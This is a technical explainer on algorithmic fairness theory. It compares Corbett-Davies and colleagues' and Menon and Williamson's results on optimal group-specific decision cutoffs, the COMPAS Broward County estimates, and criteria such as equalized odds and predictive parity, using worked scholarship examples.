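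The proof avoids this by swapping unequal numbers of people. The court jails all 100 of the higher-risk people, 40 of whom would not have offended. It releases only 50 of the lower-risk people, 40 of whom would not have offended either, so the false positive rate stays the same. The court now jails 50 more people and prevents 60 − 10 = 50 more violent crimes. Utility therefore rises by 50 − 50c, which is positive for any c below 1.

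Take any rule that satisfies predictive equality but, in at least one group, does not apply a cutoff. Let t be the cutoff that would detain the same share of that group as the rule does. The rule must then detain some share β of the group from below t and release the same share from above t.

1. Choose a score t₁ below t and a score t₂ above t so that half of the wrongly ordered people on each side lie beyond them. Release everyone below t₁ and detain everyone above t₂.
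2. The newly detained include at most (1 − t₂)β/2 people who would not offend, as a share of the group. The newly released include at least (1 − t₁)β/2, which is more.
3. Lower t₁ until the two numbers match. The false positive rate is then back at its original level, and the court releases fewer people than it newly detains.
4. The number of detainees who would not offend has not changed, so the whole increase in detainees consists of people who would. Utility rises by 1 − c for each of them.

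This argument has a small gap. The paper describes the improved rule as a cutoff rule, but the construction keeps the original decisions for people between the lowered t₁ and t₂. It therefore shows that any rule other than a cutoff can be improved, but not that a cutoff rule beats the original. The Neyman–Pearson lemma fills the gap by showing that, among all rules with a given false positive rate in a group, a cutoff catches the most people who would offend. The court can therefore replace the original rule with a cutoff in one step.

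For each share of people the court detains, exactly one pair of cutoffs gives equal false positive rates. As that share grows, both cutoffs fall and each extra detention prevents less crime, so utility has a single peak and the best pair of cutoffs is unique.

The proof also covers a looser criterion that lets the groups' false positive rates differ by up to δ. Separate cutoffs remain the best rule because the uneven swap leaves each group's false positive rate, and therefore the gap between them, unchanged. Lipton and colleagues proved the corresponding result for looser versions of demographic parity. They add that a "do no harm" condition, which requires selecting everyone in the disadvantaged group whom the unconstrained rule selects, makes little difference because it only puts a ceiling on that group's cutoff.

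### From a cost per detention to a fixed number of beds

In Theorem 3.2, the cost of each detention is fixed, but the number of detainees can vary. Adding a fairness criterion can therefore change how many people a court detains as well as whom it detains. Filling a fixed number of jail beds or awarding 60 scholarships is a different problem because the number of people selected is set in advance.

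Proposition 3.3 connects the two. Let D be the set of rules that satisfy one of the criteria, or the set of all rules. For each cost c there is a share f(c) of the pool such that the same rule solves both of these problems:

- maximise E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)] over the rules in D
- maximise E[Y d(X)] over the rules in D that detain exactly the share f(c).

To see why, suppose a rule is best at cost c and detains 30% of defendants. Every other rule in D that detains 30% has the same detention cost, 0.3c. If one of them prevented more crime, it would have higher utility, and the first rule would not be the best. So the first rule prevents the most crime of any rule in D that detains 30%.

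The argument also has to work in reverse, from the number of beds to a cost. At c = 0 the court detains everyone, and at c = 1 it detains nobody. In between, the share detained changes continuously, so every budget corresponds to some cost. This cost is m, the price of a place from the Lagrangian. In the proposition, Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the match between costs and shares as one-to-one, which strictly requires people at every score in each group, not just in the whole pool. Otherwise, several costs can lead to the same share, but every share still has at least one cost, which is enough for a fixed budget.

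Lipton and colleagues state in a corollary that separate cutoffs remain optimal for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates when the overall share selected is constrained. They also show that maximising accuracy is a special case of maximising immediate utility. A rule's expected accuracy is 2u(d, 0.5) + 1 − E[Y], and only the first term depends on the rule. The theorem therefore applies to someone who wants to make as few errors as possible.

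### The Broward County estimates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data that ProPublica journalists had collected for their investigation of COMPAS. They kept black and white defendants who received a COMPAS score within 30 days of arrest and whose arrest was not for an ordinary traffic offence. They also required either an arrest for a violent crime within two years, which counted as Y = 1, or two years outside a correctional facility without such an arrest. This left 3,377 people.

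Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated risk with a logistic regression fitted to the available features, including age, sex and prior convictions but not race. They did not use the COMPAS scores as risk estimates because the scores come in only ten levels and their designers had not fitted them to Broward County. The regression ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve this figure.

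For each criterion, they looked for the cutoffs that detain 30% of defendants and prevent the most violent crime. They chose 30% because COMPAS classed that share of defendants as medium or high risk. For conditional statistical parity, they grouped defendants by prior convictions (none, one or two, three or four, and five or more) and used eight cutoffs, one for each race in each group.

They split the data at random 100 times. Each time, they fitted the model and chose the cutoffs on 70% of the defendants, then measured the results on the other 30%. These are the averages, compared with a single cutoff that also detains 30% of defendants.

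| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means below the single cutoff. Since the number of detainees is fixed, the court releases one higher-risk person for each low-risk person it detains.

The single cutoff detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Black defendants more often had high risk scores, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

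The 17% in the table also follows from these detention rates. For the overall rate to be 30%, about 55% of the defendants must be black. Out of 1,000 defendants, the single cutoff would then detain about 218 black and 82 white defendants. Demographic parity requires detaining 30% of each group, or about 164 and 136. The court would therefore release about 55 black defendants it would have jailed under the single cutoff, and jail about 55 white defendants it would have released. About 18% of the 300 jail beds would go to different people, which agrees with the published 17% allowing for rounding.

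The conflict can remain even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk but differently shaped distributions. Under a single cutoff, the population with more high-risk people still had higher detention and false positive rates.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the best course of action unclear and don't conclude that courts should always use one cutoff. In favour of a single cutoff, they note that it holds everyone to the same standard and that race-specific cutoffs would probably face strict scrutiny in US courts. They also suggest ways to reduce the harm without separate cutoffs. A court could collect more data to make fewer errors, raise the cutoff for everyone, or replace jail with supervision in the community, so that a mistake does less damage.

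### How far to trust the estimates

The figures of 9%, 7% and 4% are relative increases, so their importance depends on how much violent crime released defendants commit. Suppose police would arrest 10% of released defendants for a violent crime under the single cutoff. With 700 of every 1,000 defendants released, that would be 70 people, and a 9% increase would add about six. If the rate were 20%, the same increase would add about 13.

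The comparison is also with an ideal rule, not with the decisions judges in Broward County made. The study does not estimate whether violent crime would rise or fall if a court replaced its judges' decisions with the best rule under demographic parity.

The table also lacks confidence intervals. Averaging over 100 splits removes most of the random variation from how the data were divided, but every split uses the same 3,377 people. If the rate of violent arrests among those released were 10%, a 9% increase would correspond to about 21 people in the whole dataset. With numbers this small, another sample from the same county could easily give an increase a few percentage points higher or lower. The ordering of the criteria is plausible, but the gap between 9% and 7% is probably too small to rely on.

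The data record arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the data overstate black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. Part of the apparent loss from requiring fairness would then come from using arrests to measure crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise this problem and argue that it is smaller for violent crime. They cite Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found that the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences was consistent with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts.

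The two-year window is also an approximation. Pretrial detention ends with the trial, so it can't prevent crimes that the defendant would have committed after that. The estimates therefore probably overstate how many crimes detention prevents, although this need not bias the percentages in either direction.

The scores are estimates too. The theorem uses the true score given all the features, including group, while the fitted model leaves race out. Race did not improve the ranking, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can rank people well and still overstate the risk in one group and understate it in another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the COMPAS scores were close to calibrated by race. Among people who scored 7, police rearrested 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants. But that check used COMPAS scores and arrests for any crime, not the new model's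 scores and arrests for violent crime. They also warn that calibrated scores can still be discriminatory, as in redlining, where lenders ignored individual information and judged people by their neighbourhood.

Two years later, Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its two-year files. ProPublica collected criminal records up to the start of April 2016, so nobody screened with COMPAS after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. It correctly dropped people screened after that date who had not reoffended but kept those who had. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders to the file on reoffending of any kind and raised its reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

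According to Barenstein, the violent crime data have the same flaw. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a selection rule of the same form, which keeps people who went two years without an arrest and anyone arrested sooner. ProPublica's ready-made file on violent crime also left out people who had reoffended only non-violently, when it should have counted them as not having committed a violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't say in the KDD paper which file they started from, but if it was this one, their data overstated the rate of violent crime for a second reason.

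It is hard to say how much these errors affect the estimates. False positive rates depend only on people who did not reoffend, so the 998 extra cases did not change them. The extra reoffenders had much the same COMPAS scores as the other reoffenders (62% scored 5 or more, compared with 63%). If the same is true of the violent crime data, the first error inflates the number of offenders by a similar proportion at every score, and with fixed cutoffs the percentage increases in crime would barely change. But removing the extra cases would change the fitted scores and the cutoffs needed to detain 30%. Barenstein corrected the reoffending rates but did not recalculate these estimates.

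Even with perfect data, the percentages would describe only one county at one detention rate. The theorem does not depend on them. It implies that a fairness criterion lowers utility whenever its group cutoffs differ from the single cutoff, by an amount that depends on the score distributions and the budget.

### What changed by 2023

Corbett-Davies and Goel made a stronger case for a single cutoff in 2018, arguing that it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available. They allowed for exceptions, such as a university whose students all benefit from a diverse student body.

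The 2023 paper of the same name, which has three additional authors, builds its analysis around this kind of exception. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues separate decisions where people broadly agree on what is best, such as diabetes screening, from decisions that involve a trade-off. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the cutoff from 1.5% to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. But some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a test they ought to have, and some White Americans at low risk would have one that isn't worth the trouble.

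College admissions are their example of the second kind. Places are limited, so the paper adds a budget. Admissions committee members all want a better-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. The authors call a policy Pareto efficient if no other policy within the budget is at least as good in every member's view and better in at least one member's. They prove that every Pareto efficient policy sets a cutoff for each group (the cutoffs may be equal), provided that the members agree on how to rank applicants within a group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. The reason is again that any policy without such cutoffs could be improved, in every member's view, by swapping applicants within a group.

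Suppose the scholarship fund's trustees have no fairness constraint but count each scholarship to group B as worth some extra fraction of a success. Moving each of the first ten places from group A to group B loses 0.2 successes. Moving the eleventh would lose 0.6, because it would go from someone at 0.8 to someone at 0.2. If the trustees value a scholarship to group B at anything between 0.2 and 0.6 extra successes, they will choose 30 places for each group. Demographic parity gives the same allocation, with the same cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, but here it is the trustees' best choice rather than a loss imposed by a constraint.

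For this reason, Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not treat demographic parity and equal false positive rates as always wasteful under a budget in their 2023 paper. With two groups, a committee chooses two cutoffs. The budget and the criterion each impose one condition, so a pair of cutoffs can sometimes meet both and still be Pareto efficient. They still advise committees to compare the consequences of different policies directly, because the cutoffs that satisfy a criterion may not strike a balance that anyone on the committee wants.

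## What did Menon and Williamson prove?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues looked for the best rule among those that satisfy a fairness criterion. A decision maker might instead accept some unfairness if removing it would reduce accuracy too much. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, studied this trade-off. They asked how accurate decisions can be at a given level of fairness, and which rule achieves that accuracy. They also covered the case where the decision maker doesn't know people's groups. Lemma and proposition numbers here follow the preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017).

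### Guessing the group from the decision

Their starting point is cost-sensitive risk, which puts a price on each kind of mistake. Passing over someone who has the outcome costs 1 − c, and selecting someone who does not costs c. If q is the base rate of the pool and FNR is the false negative rate (1 minus the true positive rate), the average cost per person is

CS(d; c) = (1 − c) q FNR + c (1 − q) FPR.

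At c = 0.5, this is half the share of decisions that are wrong. At c = 0.2, missing a success is four times as bad as wasting a place. Menon and Williamson rewrite the same quantity as

CS(d; c) = (1 − c) q − E[d(X)(r(X) − c)].

The first term is the same for every rule, and the second is the immediate utility defined by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. Minimising cost-sensitive risk is therefore the same as maximising immediate utility, and without a fairness requirement the best rule is again a single cutoff at c.

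The new idea is to measure unfairness with the same tool. Suppose someone sees only who won a scholarship and guesses that the winners are from group A and everyone else is from group B. If the groups have the same selection rate, these guesses are no better than a coin flip. With the single cutoff of 0.6, the fund selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, so the guesser is wrong about 60% of A and 20% of B. The balanced error, which is the average of these two error rates, is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

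Lemma 2 states that the difference between the selection rates, which the literature calls the mean difference, equals 1 minus twice the balanced error. In the example, that is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Capping the difference at τ is therefore the same as requiring a balanced error of at least (1 − τ)/2. (The preprint prints one inequality in this lemma the wrong way round.)

Lemma 1 does the same for the disparate impact ratio, which is B's selection rate divided by A's. The ratio is at least τ exactly when

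(1 − c) FNR + c FPR ≥ 1 − c, with c = 1/(1 + τ),

where FNR and FPR are now the guesser's error rates, 60% and 20% in the example. For a minimum ratio of 0.8, c is 5/9 and the weighted error has to reach 0.444. Under the single cutoff it is only 0.378, so the fund fails the test, as it should with a ratio of 0.5. The lemma gives the right verdict at any chosen minimum, but the weighted error is not a formula for the ratio itself.

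A guesser who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, because reversing the guesses makes them accurate. If the fund selected 20% of A and 40% of B, the balanced error would be 60%, which looks fairer than the 50% from a coin flip. Menon and Williamson therefore bound the error from above as well as below. For the mean difference, this caps the gap in both directions. For the ratio, the upper bound compares the share of each group that is rejected, which is a weak test when places are scarce. A rule that selects 10% of B and 1% of A passes this test at a threshold of 0.8, because it rejects 90% of B and 99% of A, a ratio of 0.91.

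*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) applies this reduction, Lemma 1, to the problem of making an existing model fairer while changing few of its decisions.

### The best rule

The decision maker now wants good predictions of the outcome and bad predictions of the group. Menon and Williamson minimise

CS(d; c) − k CS_G(d; c'),

where CS_G is the guesser's cost-sensitive risk, with its own cost parameter c', and k is the weight on fairness. Let a(x) be the probability that someone with features x belongs to group A. By the same rewriting as before, the whole expression is a constant minus

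E[d(X)(r(X) − c − k(a(X) − c'))].

Each person contributes separately to this average, so the best rule selects everyone whose contribution is positive. That is Proposition 3:

select when r(x) > c + k(a(x) − c').

Menon and Williamson call this an instance-dependent threshold because the cutoff varies from person to person. When k is positive, the cutoff is higher for people whose features are more typical of group A. People in the same group can therefore face different cutoffs under a group-blind rule.

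Proposition 4 covers equal opportunity. Here the guesser sees only people who have the outcome, so the relevant probability is a₁(x) = P(G = A | X = x, Y = 1). The best rule is to

select when r(x) × (1 − (k/q)(a₁(x) − c')) > c.

The correction multiplies the score instead of shifting the cutoff, as it did in the Lagrangian solution for equal opportunity.

If the decision maker knows everyone's group, a(x) is 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B. Proposition 3 then reduces to two constant cutoffs, which is Corollary 5:

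in group A, r > c + k(1 − c')

in group B, r > c − k c'.

Suppose group A makes up 30% of a pool, and take c = 0.5, c' = 0.3 and k = 0.2. The cutoffs are 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 for A and 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44 for B. The distance between them is always k, here 0.2. (This k equals the multiplier from the Lagrangian for demographic parity, also written k, divided by p_A p_B, the product of the groups' shares.) The average cutoff, weighted by the groups' shares, is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.5, which is c.

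The average equals c because c' equals A's share of the pool, which makes the fairness term depend only on the difference between the selection rates. If the criterion is instead a minimum ratio of 0.8 between the rates, c' is about 0.35 in this pool, and with k still at 0.2 the cutoffs fall to 0.63 and 0.43, averaging 0.49. Adding one percentage point to both selection rates brings their ratio closer to 1 without changing their difference, so a ratio criterion favours selecting more people.

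### Adding a budget

Menon and Williamson do not limit how many people the rule selects. The number depends on c, k, c' and the scores in the pool, and it can exceed the number of places.

A budget limit adds the term m(E[d(X)] − b) to the expression to be minimised, where m is a penalty for each place filled, as before. This raises the penalty for selecting someone by m, so c becomes c + m in the formulas for the best rule. The cutoffs in Corollary 5 become c + m + k(1 − c') and c + m − k c'. If the original rule already fits within the budget, m is zero and the cutoffs stay the same.

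With a fixed number of places, the scholarship fund doesn't need c or c', because they shift everyone's cutoff by the same amount and m adjusts until the places are filled. The fund can rank people by r(x) − k a(x) and select from the top. With k = 0.4, it takes 0.4 off every score in group A. The 20 people in group B at 0.8 and 0.6 come first. Next come A's 30 people at 0.8, whose scores drop to 0.4, tied with B's ten people at 0.4. These 40 people exactly fill the remaining places, which gives the same selection as demographic parity.

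The example also shows how a penalty differs from a constraint. Here k acts like the extra value that the trustees placed on a scholarship to group B, so the allocation jumps from 40 and 20 places to 30 each as k passes 0.2. At exactly 0.2, A's ten people at 0.6 tie with B's ten people at 0.4, so any split of the last ten places is equally good. A fund that wants to halve the gap, with 35 places for A and 25 for B, can set this as a constraint, but no value of k makes it the only best allocation. Menon and Williamson acknowledge that when there are finitely many combinations of features, some k gives the penalised and constrained problems matching optimal values, but a solution to the penalised problem may not satisfy the constraint. Such ties are rare with continuous scores and known groups.

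### The fairness frontier

Menon and Williamson define the fairness frontier F(τ) as the smallest loss in performance, relative to the best unconstrained rule, among rules whose fairness is at least τ, the level the decision maker demands. F(τ) never falls as τ rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer rules to choose from.

Menon and Williamson also prove, in Lemma 7, that the frontier is convex when a cost-sensitive risk measures fairness, so each further point cut from the gap loses at least as many successes as the one before. The proof mixes two rules. Suppose one rule leaves a gap of 20 points and loses no successes, while another leaves no gap and loses 2. Using each rule with probability one half gives an average gap of 10 points and loses 1 success on average. The best rule with a 10-point gap can't lose more than that, so the frontier never rises above the straight line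 between two of its points. Zeng and colleagues later proved the same for every measure of disparity that is linear in the decisions.

As Menon and Williamson warn, the result does not extend to the disparate impact ratio, because Lemma 1 matches only the pass marks. With 60 scholarships, raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75 moves 5.7 places from A to B on average and loses 1.14 successes. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 moves another 4.3 places and loses 0.86. The second step loses less because it moves fewer places, and each place moved loses 0.2 successes in both steps. Whether the loss grows with each equal step toward fairness can therefore depend on the units used to measure fairness.

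### How much fairness is free

Some fairness costs nothing, because the unconstrained rule already has it. Proposition 8 expresses this free amount in terms of how far the outcome and the group are out of step. It is the guesser's risk under the unconstrained rule, which has two parts. (The proposition also takes the reversed guesses into account and uses whichever risk is smaller.)

1. The first part counts the people for whom r(x) and a(x) fall on opposite sides of their cutoffs c and c', with each person weighted by the distance between a(x) and c'. These are people who look like members of A but are passed over, or who look like members of B but are selected.
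2. The second part is the smallest risk that any guesser could achieve using all the features. It is large when the features reveal little about the group, and zero when the decision maker knows everyone's group.

In the scholarship example, only the first part matters. Under the single cutoff, 60 people in A don't win a scholarship and 20 people in B do, so the guesser is wrong about 80 of the 200 people, or 40%. By Lemma 2, the gap is 20 points, so a cap of 20 points or more requires no change to the single cutoff.

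Menon and Williamson illustrate the idea with people spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Everyone to the right of 0 has the outcome, and everyone to the right of some point t belongs to the group. If t is 0, selecting exactly the people with the outcome also selects exactly the members of the group, so any fairness requirement reduces accuracy. As t moves to the right, more of the people selected are from outside the group, and a stricter fairness requirement can be met without losing accuracy.

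### Who pays for the rest

Beyond the free amount, Proposition 9 gives the cost:

F(τ) = E[ |r(X) − c| × 1{the decision on X flips} ].

The indicator is 1 if the best fair rule and the unconstrained rule make different decisions about a person, and 0 otherwise. If the fair rule needs a lottery, the probability that the two decisions differ replaces the indicator.

If cutoffs of 0.64 for group A and 0.44 for group B replace a shared cutoff of 0.5, someone in A with a score of 0.6 is no longer selected, which adds 0.1 to the cost. Someone in B with a score of 0.46 is now selected, which adds 0.04. Someone in either group with a score of 0.9 or 0.2 gets the same decision as before, which adds nothing.

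For the scholarship fund, demographic parity flips the decisions on A's ten people at 0.6 and B's ten people at 0.4. With c + m in place of c, the total distance is 10(0.6 − c − m) + 10(c + m − 0.4) = 2, which is the loss of two successes found earlier. The terms in c and m cancel because equal numbers of people gain and lose places.

The formula also explains why small corrections tend to add little loss. If scores are spread smoothly around c and the decision maker knows everyone's group, doubling k roughly doubles both the number of people whose decisions flip and their average distance from c. The loss therefore roughly quadruples, while the reduction in the gap only doubles. In the example with people on a line, the frontier rises in a straight line because every score is either 0 or 1, so each flip adds the same loss. The frontier bends when Menon and Williamson replace those scores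 with a smooth curve.

### From formula to method

Menon and Williamson turn Proposition 3 into a plug-in method. The decision maker estimates r(x) and a(x) separately, for example with two logistic regressions, and puts the estimates into the formula. If the group is known, a single model of the outcome is enough. Changing k moves the cutoffs without retraining, so the decision maker can try many values and choose a point on the trade-off curve. For the ratio, the decision maker also has to tune c'.

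The main alternative was to add a fairness penalty to model training. Training algorithms usually need smooth approximations to the error rates. Menon and Williamson point out that adding the penalty generally makes the training problem non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution, and that a model that looks fair under the smooth approximation may still make unfair decisions.

Menon and Williamson ran two experiments on the German credit data, a standard dataset of loan applicants. They used whether an applicant was over 25 as the sensitive feature. In the first experiment, they trained models to predict this feature, adding different amounts of noise to the training labels so that some models predicted better than others. For every model, the test in Lemma 1 agreed with a direct calculation of whether the ratio reached 0.8. This suggests the code is correct, but it adds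 no evidence for the lemma, which is an algebraic identity and so holds on any dataset.

The second experiment compared the plug-in method with Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues' training method, which uses a smooth approximation. Both were meant to predict the applicants' outcomes while limiting the mean difference. The plug-in method was generally competitive and made fewer errors when the fairness requirement was strict.

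On 10,000 simulated cases, the two methods performed almost equally well, though this time the plug-in method was slightly worse at strict levels. Menon and Williamson suspected that plain logistic regression was the wrong model for data whose true boundaries were curved. When they gave both methods squared terms as inputs, the plug-in method did slightly better than the other. The formula is optimal for the true probabilities, so the method's success depends on how well the models estimate them.

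Menon and Williamson left open whether the plug-in rule approaches the best rule as the amount of data grows, and how much a limited sample distorts the trade-off. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) studies how to estimate the frontier from data, again using cutoffs that depend on the distribution of scores.

### How the two papers differ

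The papers share an objective, and both find that the best rule compares the true score with a cutoff. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, say that one treats fairness as a constraint to satisfy and the other as a measure to optimise. They add that both results are limited to immediate utility.

| | Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Menon and Williamson |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness requirement | Exact, with a remark on looser versions | A penalty, or a minimum level of fairness |
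| Group membership | Known | Known or inferred from other features |
| Criteria | Demographic parity, conditional statistical parity, predictive equality | Demographic parity and equal opportunity, as differences or ratios |
| Budget | Proposition 3.3 | None |
| Cost of fairness | Estimates for one county with 30% of defendants detained | A general formula and the shape of the frontier |

The first row is less clear-cut than summaries of the papers suggest. Menon and Williamson wrote in their preprint that they knew of no earlier work on the best rules for approximate fairness, and Zeng and colleagues, in a table, credit them but not Corbett-Davies and colleagues with covering this topic. However, the KDD paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues covers one case, the looser version of predictive equality, in a short remark.

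Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that group cutoffs exist and search for them numerically. Menon and Williamson give the cutoffs in terms of k, but the decision maker still has to find the k that produces the desired level of fairness. Zeng and colleagues point out that neither paper gives explicit solutions for the cutoffs, and they derive such solutions.

Menon and Williamson also consider only one sensitive feature with two values. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends their approach to several features. The correction to the cutoff there is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group.

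Later authors sometimes cite the two papers together for the claim that group-specific cutoffs are optimal under a budget. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove this for exact criteria and known groups by combining Theorem 3.2 with Proposition 3.3. Menon and Williamson prove that two constant cutoffs, one for each group, are best when the group is an input. Their result has no budget, which has to be added through a penalty on each place filled. When the group is not an input, their result contradicts the claim, because the cutoff generally varies within each group.

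Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) make the opposite mistake in *Resource-constrained Fairness*. They write that earlier studies of the cost of fairness, including the one by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, did not consider limited resources. That is true of Menon and Williamson, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues hold the number of detainees fixed in Proposition 3.3 and in their Broward County estimates. Goethals and colleagues are right that those estimates cover only one detention rate and can't show how the cost varies with the budget.

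Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, study programmes that can help only a fixed number of people. They describe Menon and Williamson's method more carefully, as equivalent to group-specific thresholds "under certain conditions".

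## Which fairness criteria give each group a cutoff, and which do not?

Under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, selecting someone changes the gap between the groups by an amount that depends only on the person's group and score. This property leads to group cutoffs. Some other criteria lack it. Others have it, but the best rule under them may turn away people in a group while selecting lower scorers from the same group, and sometimes it selects the lowest scorers first.

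### The general rule

Zeng and colleagues call a disparity measure linear if it equals E[d(X) w(X)], where w(x) is each person's weight. They call it bilinear if the weight is also a straight-line function of the true score r within each group g, so that w = s_g r + b_g. If the gap is A's rate minus B's, the three familiar criteria have these weights.

| Criterion | Weight on a person in A | Weight on a person in B |
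|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/p_A | −1/p_B |
| Equal opportunity | r/(p_A q_A) | −r/(p_B q_B) |
| Predictive equality | (1 − r)/(p_A(1 − q_A)) | −(1 − r)/(p_B(1 − q_B)) |

As before, m is the price of a place and k the price of the gap. Selecting a person then adds r − m − k(s_g r + b_g), and the best rule selects everyone in group g for whom

(1 − k s_g) r > m + k b_g.

If 1 − k s_g is positive, the rule is an ordinary cutoff. If 1 − k s_g is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the rule is an upper-bound cutoff that selects people below a certain score. If both sides are zero, nobody in the group adds or subtracts anything, so the formula doesn't determine whom to select.

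For the three criteria in the table, a zero or negative coefficient always means selecting everybody in a group or nobody. Under other criteria, it can mean selecting only some of the group.

### Equalized odds

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the ROC plot. That point can't be above either group's ROC curve, which shows the best true positive rate achievable at each false positive rate.

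Of the scholarship fund's 200 applicants, 78 would graduate and 122 would not. To fill 60 places, the common rates must satisfy 78 TPR + 122 FPR = 60. The best point that meets this condition and lies under both curves has a false positive rate of about 15.3% and a true positive rate of about 53.0%. Group A then gets 32.6 places and group B gets 27.4, with 41.3 expected successes.

This point is on B's curve, so the fund selects B from the top down, taking everyone at 0.8 and 0.6 and, on average, 7.4 of the ten people at 0.4. A's curve is higher here. A's scores would allow a true positive rate of 59.6% at the same false positive rate of 15.3%, so the fund has to select A less accurately than it could.

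The top 32.6 people in A would produce 25.6 successes, but equalized odds allows only 24.4. To meet that limit, the fund could give 23.9 places to the 30 people at 0.8 and 8.7 to the ten at 0.6, or 29.7 places to people at 0.8 and 2.9 to people at 0.2. Many other combinations work equally well, but all of them turn away somebody at 0.8 in favour of somebody in A with a lower score.

The budget determines which group suffers this, because the two curves cross. Below a false positive rate of about 9.5%, B's curve is higher. With roughly 46.5 places, the common point would be where the curves cross, and the fund could select both groups from the top down. With fewer places, it would have to select B less accurately than B's scores allow.

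Equalized odds constrains two gaps between the groups, so the general rule has two multipliers, one for each gap. At the multiplier values that solve the fund's problem, the terms in the rule cancel for everyone in group A, whatever their score. The rule therefore gives A no cutoff, and only the requirement to match B's error rates determines how accurate A's selection must be.

For this reason, Theorem 4.7 of Zeng and colleagues appears too strong. It concerns a looser version of equalized odds, in which neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates may exceed a tolerance δ, and it gives group cutoffs as the best rule for every δ above zero. Suppose one group's ROC curve lies well above the other's except at the two corners. If δ is small, a pair of cutoffs can then meet the criterion only by selecting almost nobody or almost everybody, and a rule that selects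 one group less accurately than it could may make far fewer errors. The problem arises at values of the theorem's two multipliers where a whole group's contribution vanishes, but the theorem restricts the multipliers to ranges that stop just short of those values.

In the scholarship example, no pair of cutoffs that fills all 60 places can bring both gaps below about 2.4 percentage points. Cutoffs are enough if the fund accepts gaps of that size.

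Accuracy parity, which requires decisions to be wrong equally often in each group, can by itself make a constant cutoff for each group suboptimal under a budget. Selecting someone with score r changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2r, which is linear in the score. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* concludes that a constant cutoff for each group is best under this criterion when the rule can use group membership, but it covers only the case without a budget.

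Under the single cutoff, the fund is wrong about 26% of A and 24% of B. The best way to equalise these error rates with 60 places is to leave A's selection alone and make B's worse. B's 20 places could go to the ten people at 0.8, five of the ten at 0.6 and five of the ten at 0.4. Both error rates are then 26%, and the fund expects 43 successes. The best pair of ordinary cutoffs that equalises the rates gives 55 places to A and 5 to B, and the fund then expects 40 successes.

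### Predictive parity

Predictive parity concerns precision, the number of successes among the people selected divided by the number selected. The selection rule determines both numbers, so precision is not linear in the decisions. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) point out in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that the Neyman–Pearson argument therefore no longer applies, and they give a direct proof instead.

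If the fund awards all 60 scholarships and both groups have the same precision, the number of successes is 60 times that precision. To maximize successes, the fund needs the highest common precision at which it can still award all 60. Selecting from the top down within each group lets the fund award the most scholarships at a given precision, provided that precision is at least the group's base rate.

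In the example, the highest common precision is about 72.2%. At that precision, group A gets 43.5 places and group B gets 16.5, with 43.3 expected successes. The cutoffs are 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, with lotteries at both. Group A already had twice as many places as B under the single cutoff, and it now gets more. This is because A had the higher precision (75% against 70%), and the fund has to lower it by admitting weaker applicants from A.

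If the fund selects a group's highest scorers first, its precision in that group can't be lower than the group's base rate, since even selecting everyone gives exactly the base rate. To reach a lower precision, the fund has to favour low scorers.

Suppose group A had only ten applicants, five at 0.9 and five at 0.7, while group B stayed the same and the fund had 25 places. A's base rate is 80%, so any ordinary cutoff in A gives a precision of at least 80%. B can match that only by selecting just its ten people at 0.8. The fund would then select those ten and all of A, for 16 expected successes, and leave five places empty. It could do better by selecting B's 20 people at 0.8 and 0.6, whose precision is 70%, and the five people in A at 0.7. This fills every place and gives 17.5 expected successes, but it rejects the five people in A at 0.9, who are the strongest applicants in the pool.

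Zeng and colleagues give a condition under which all the best rules under predictive parity are group cutoffs. Their model puts a cost on each type of error and has no budget. The condition is that, at the best cutoff without a fairness constraint, every group's precision is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. The original scholarship pool meets this condition, with a lowest precision of 70% and a highest base rate of 46%. In the 25-place variant, B's precision without the constraint would be 73%, which is below A's base rate of 80%, so the condition fails.

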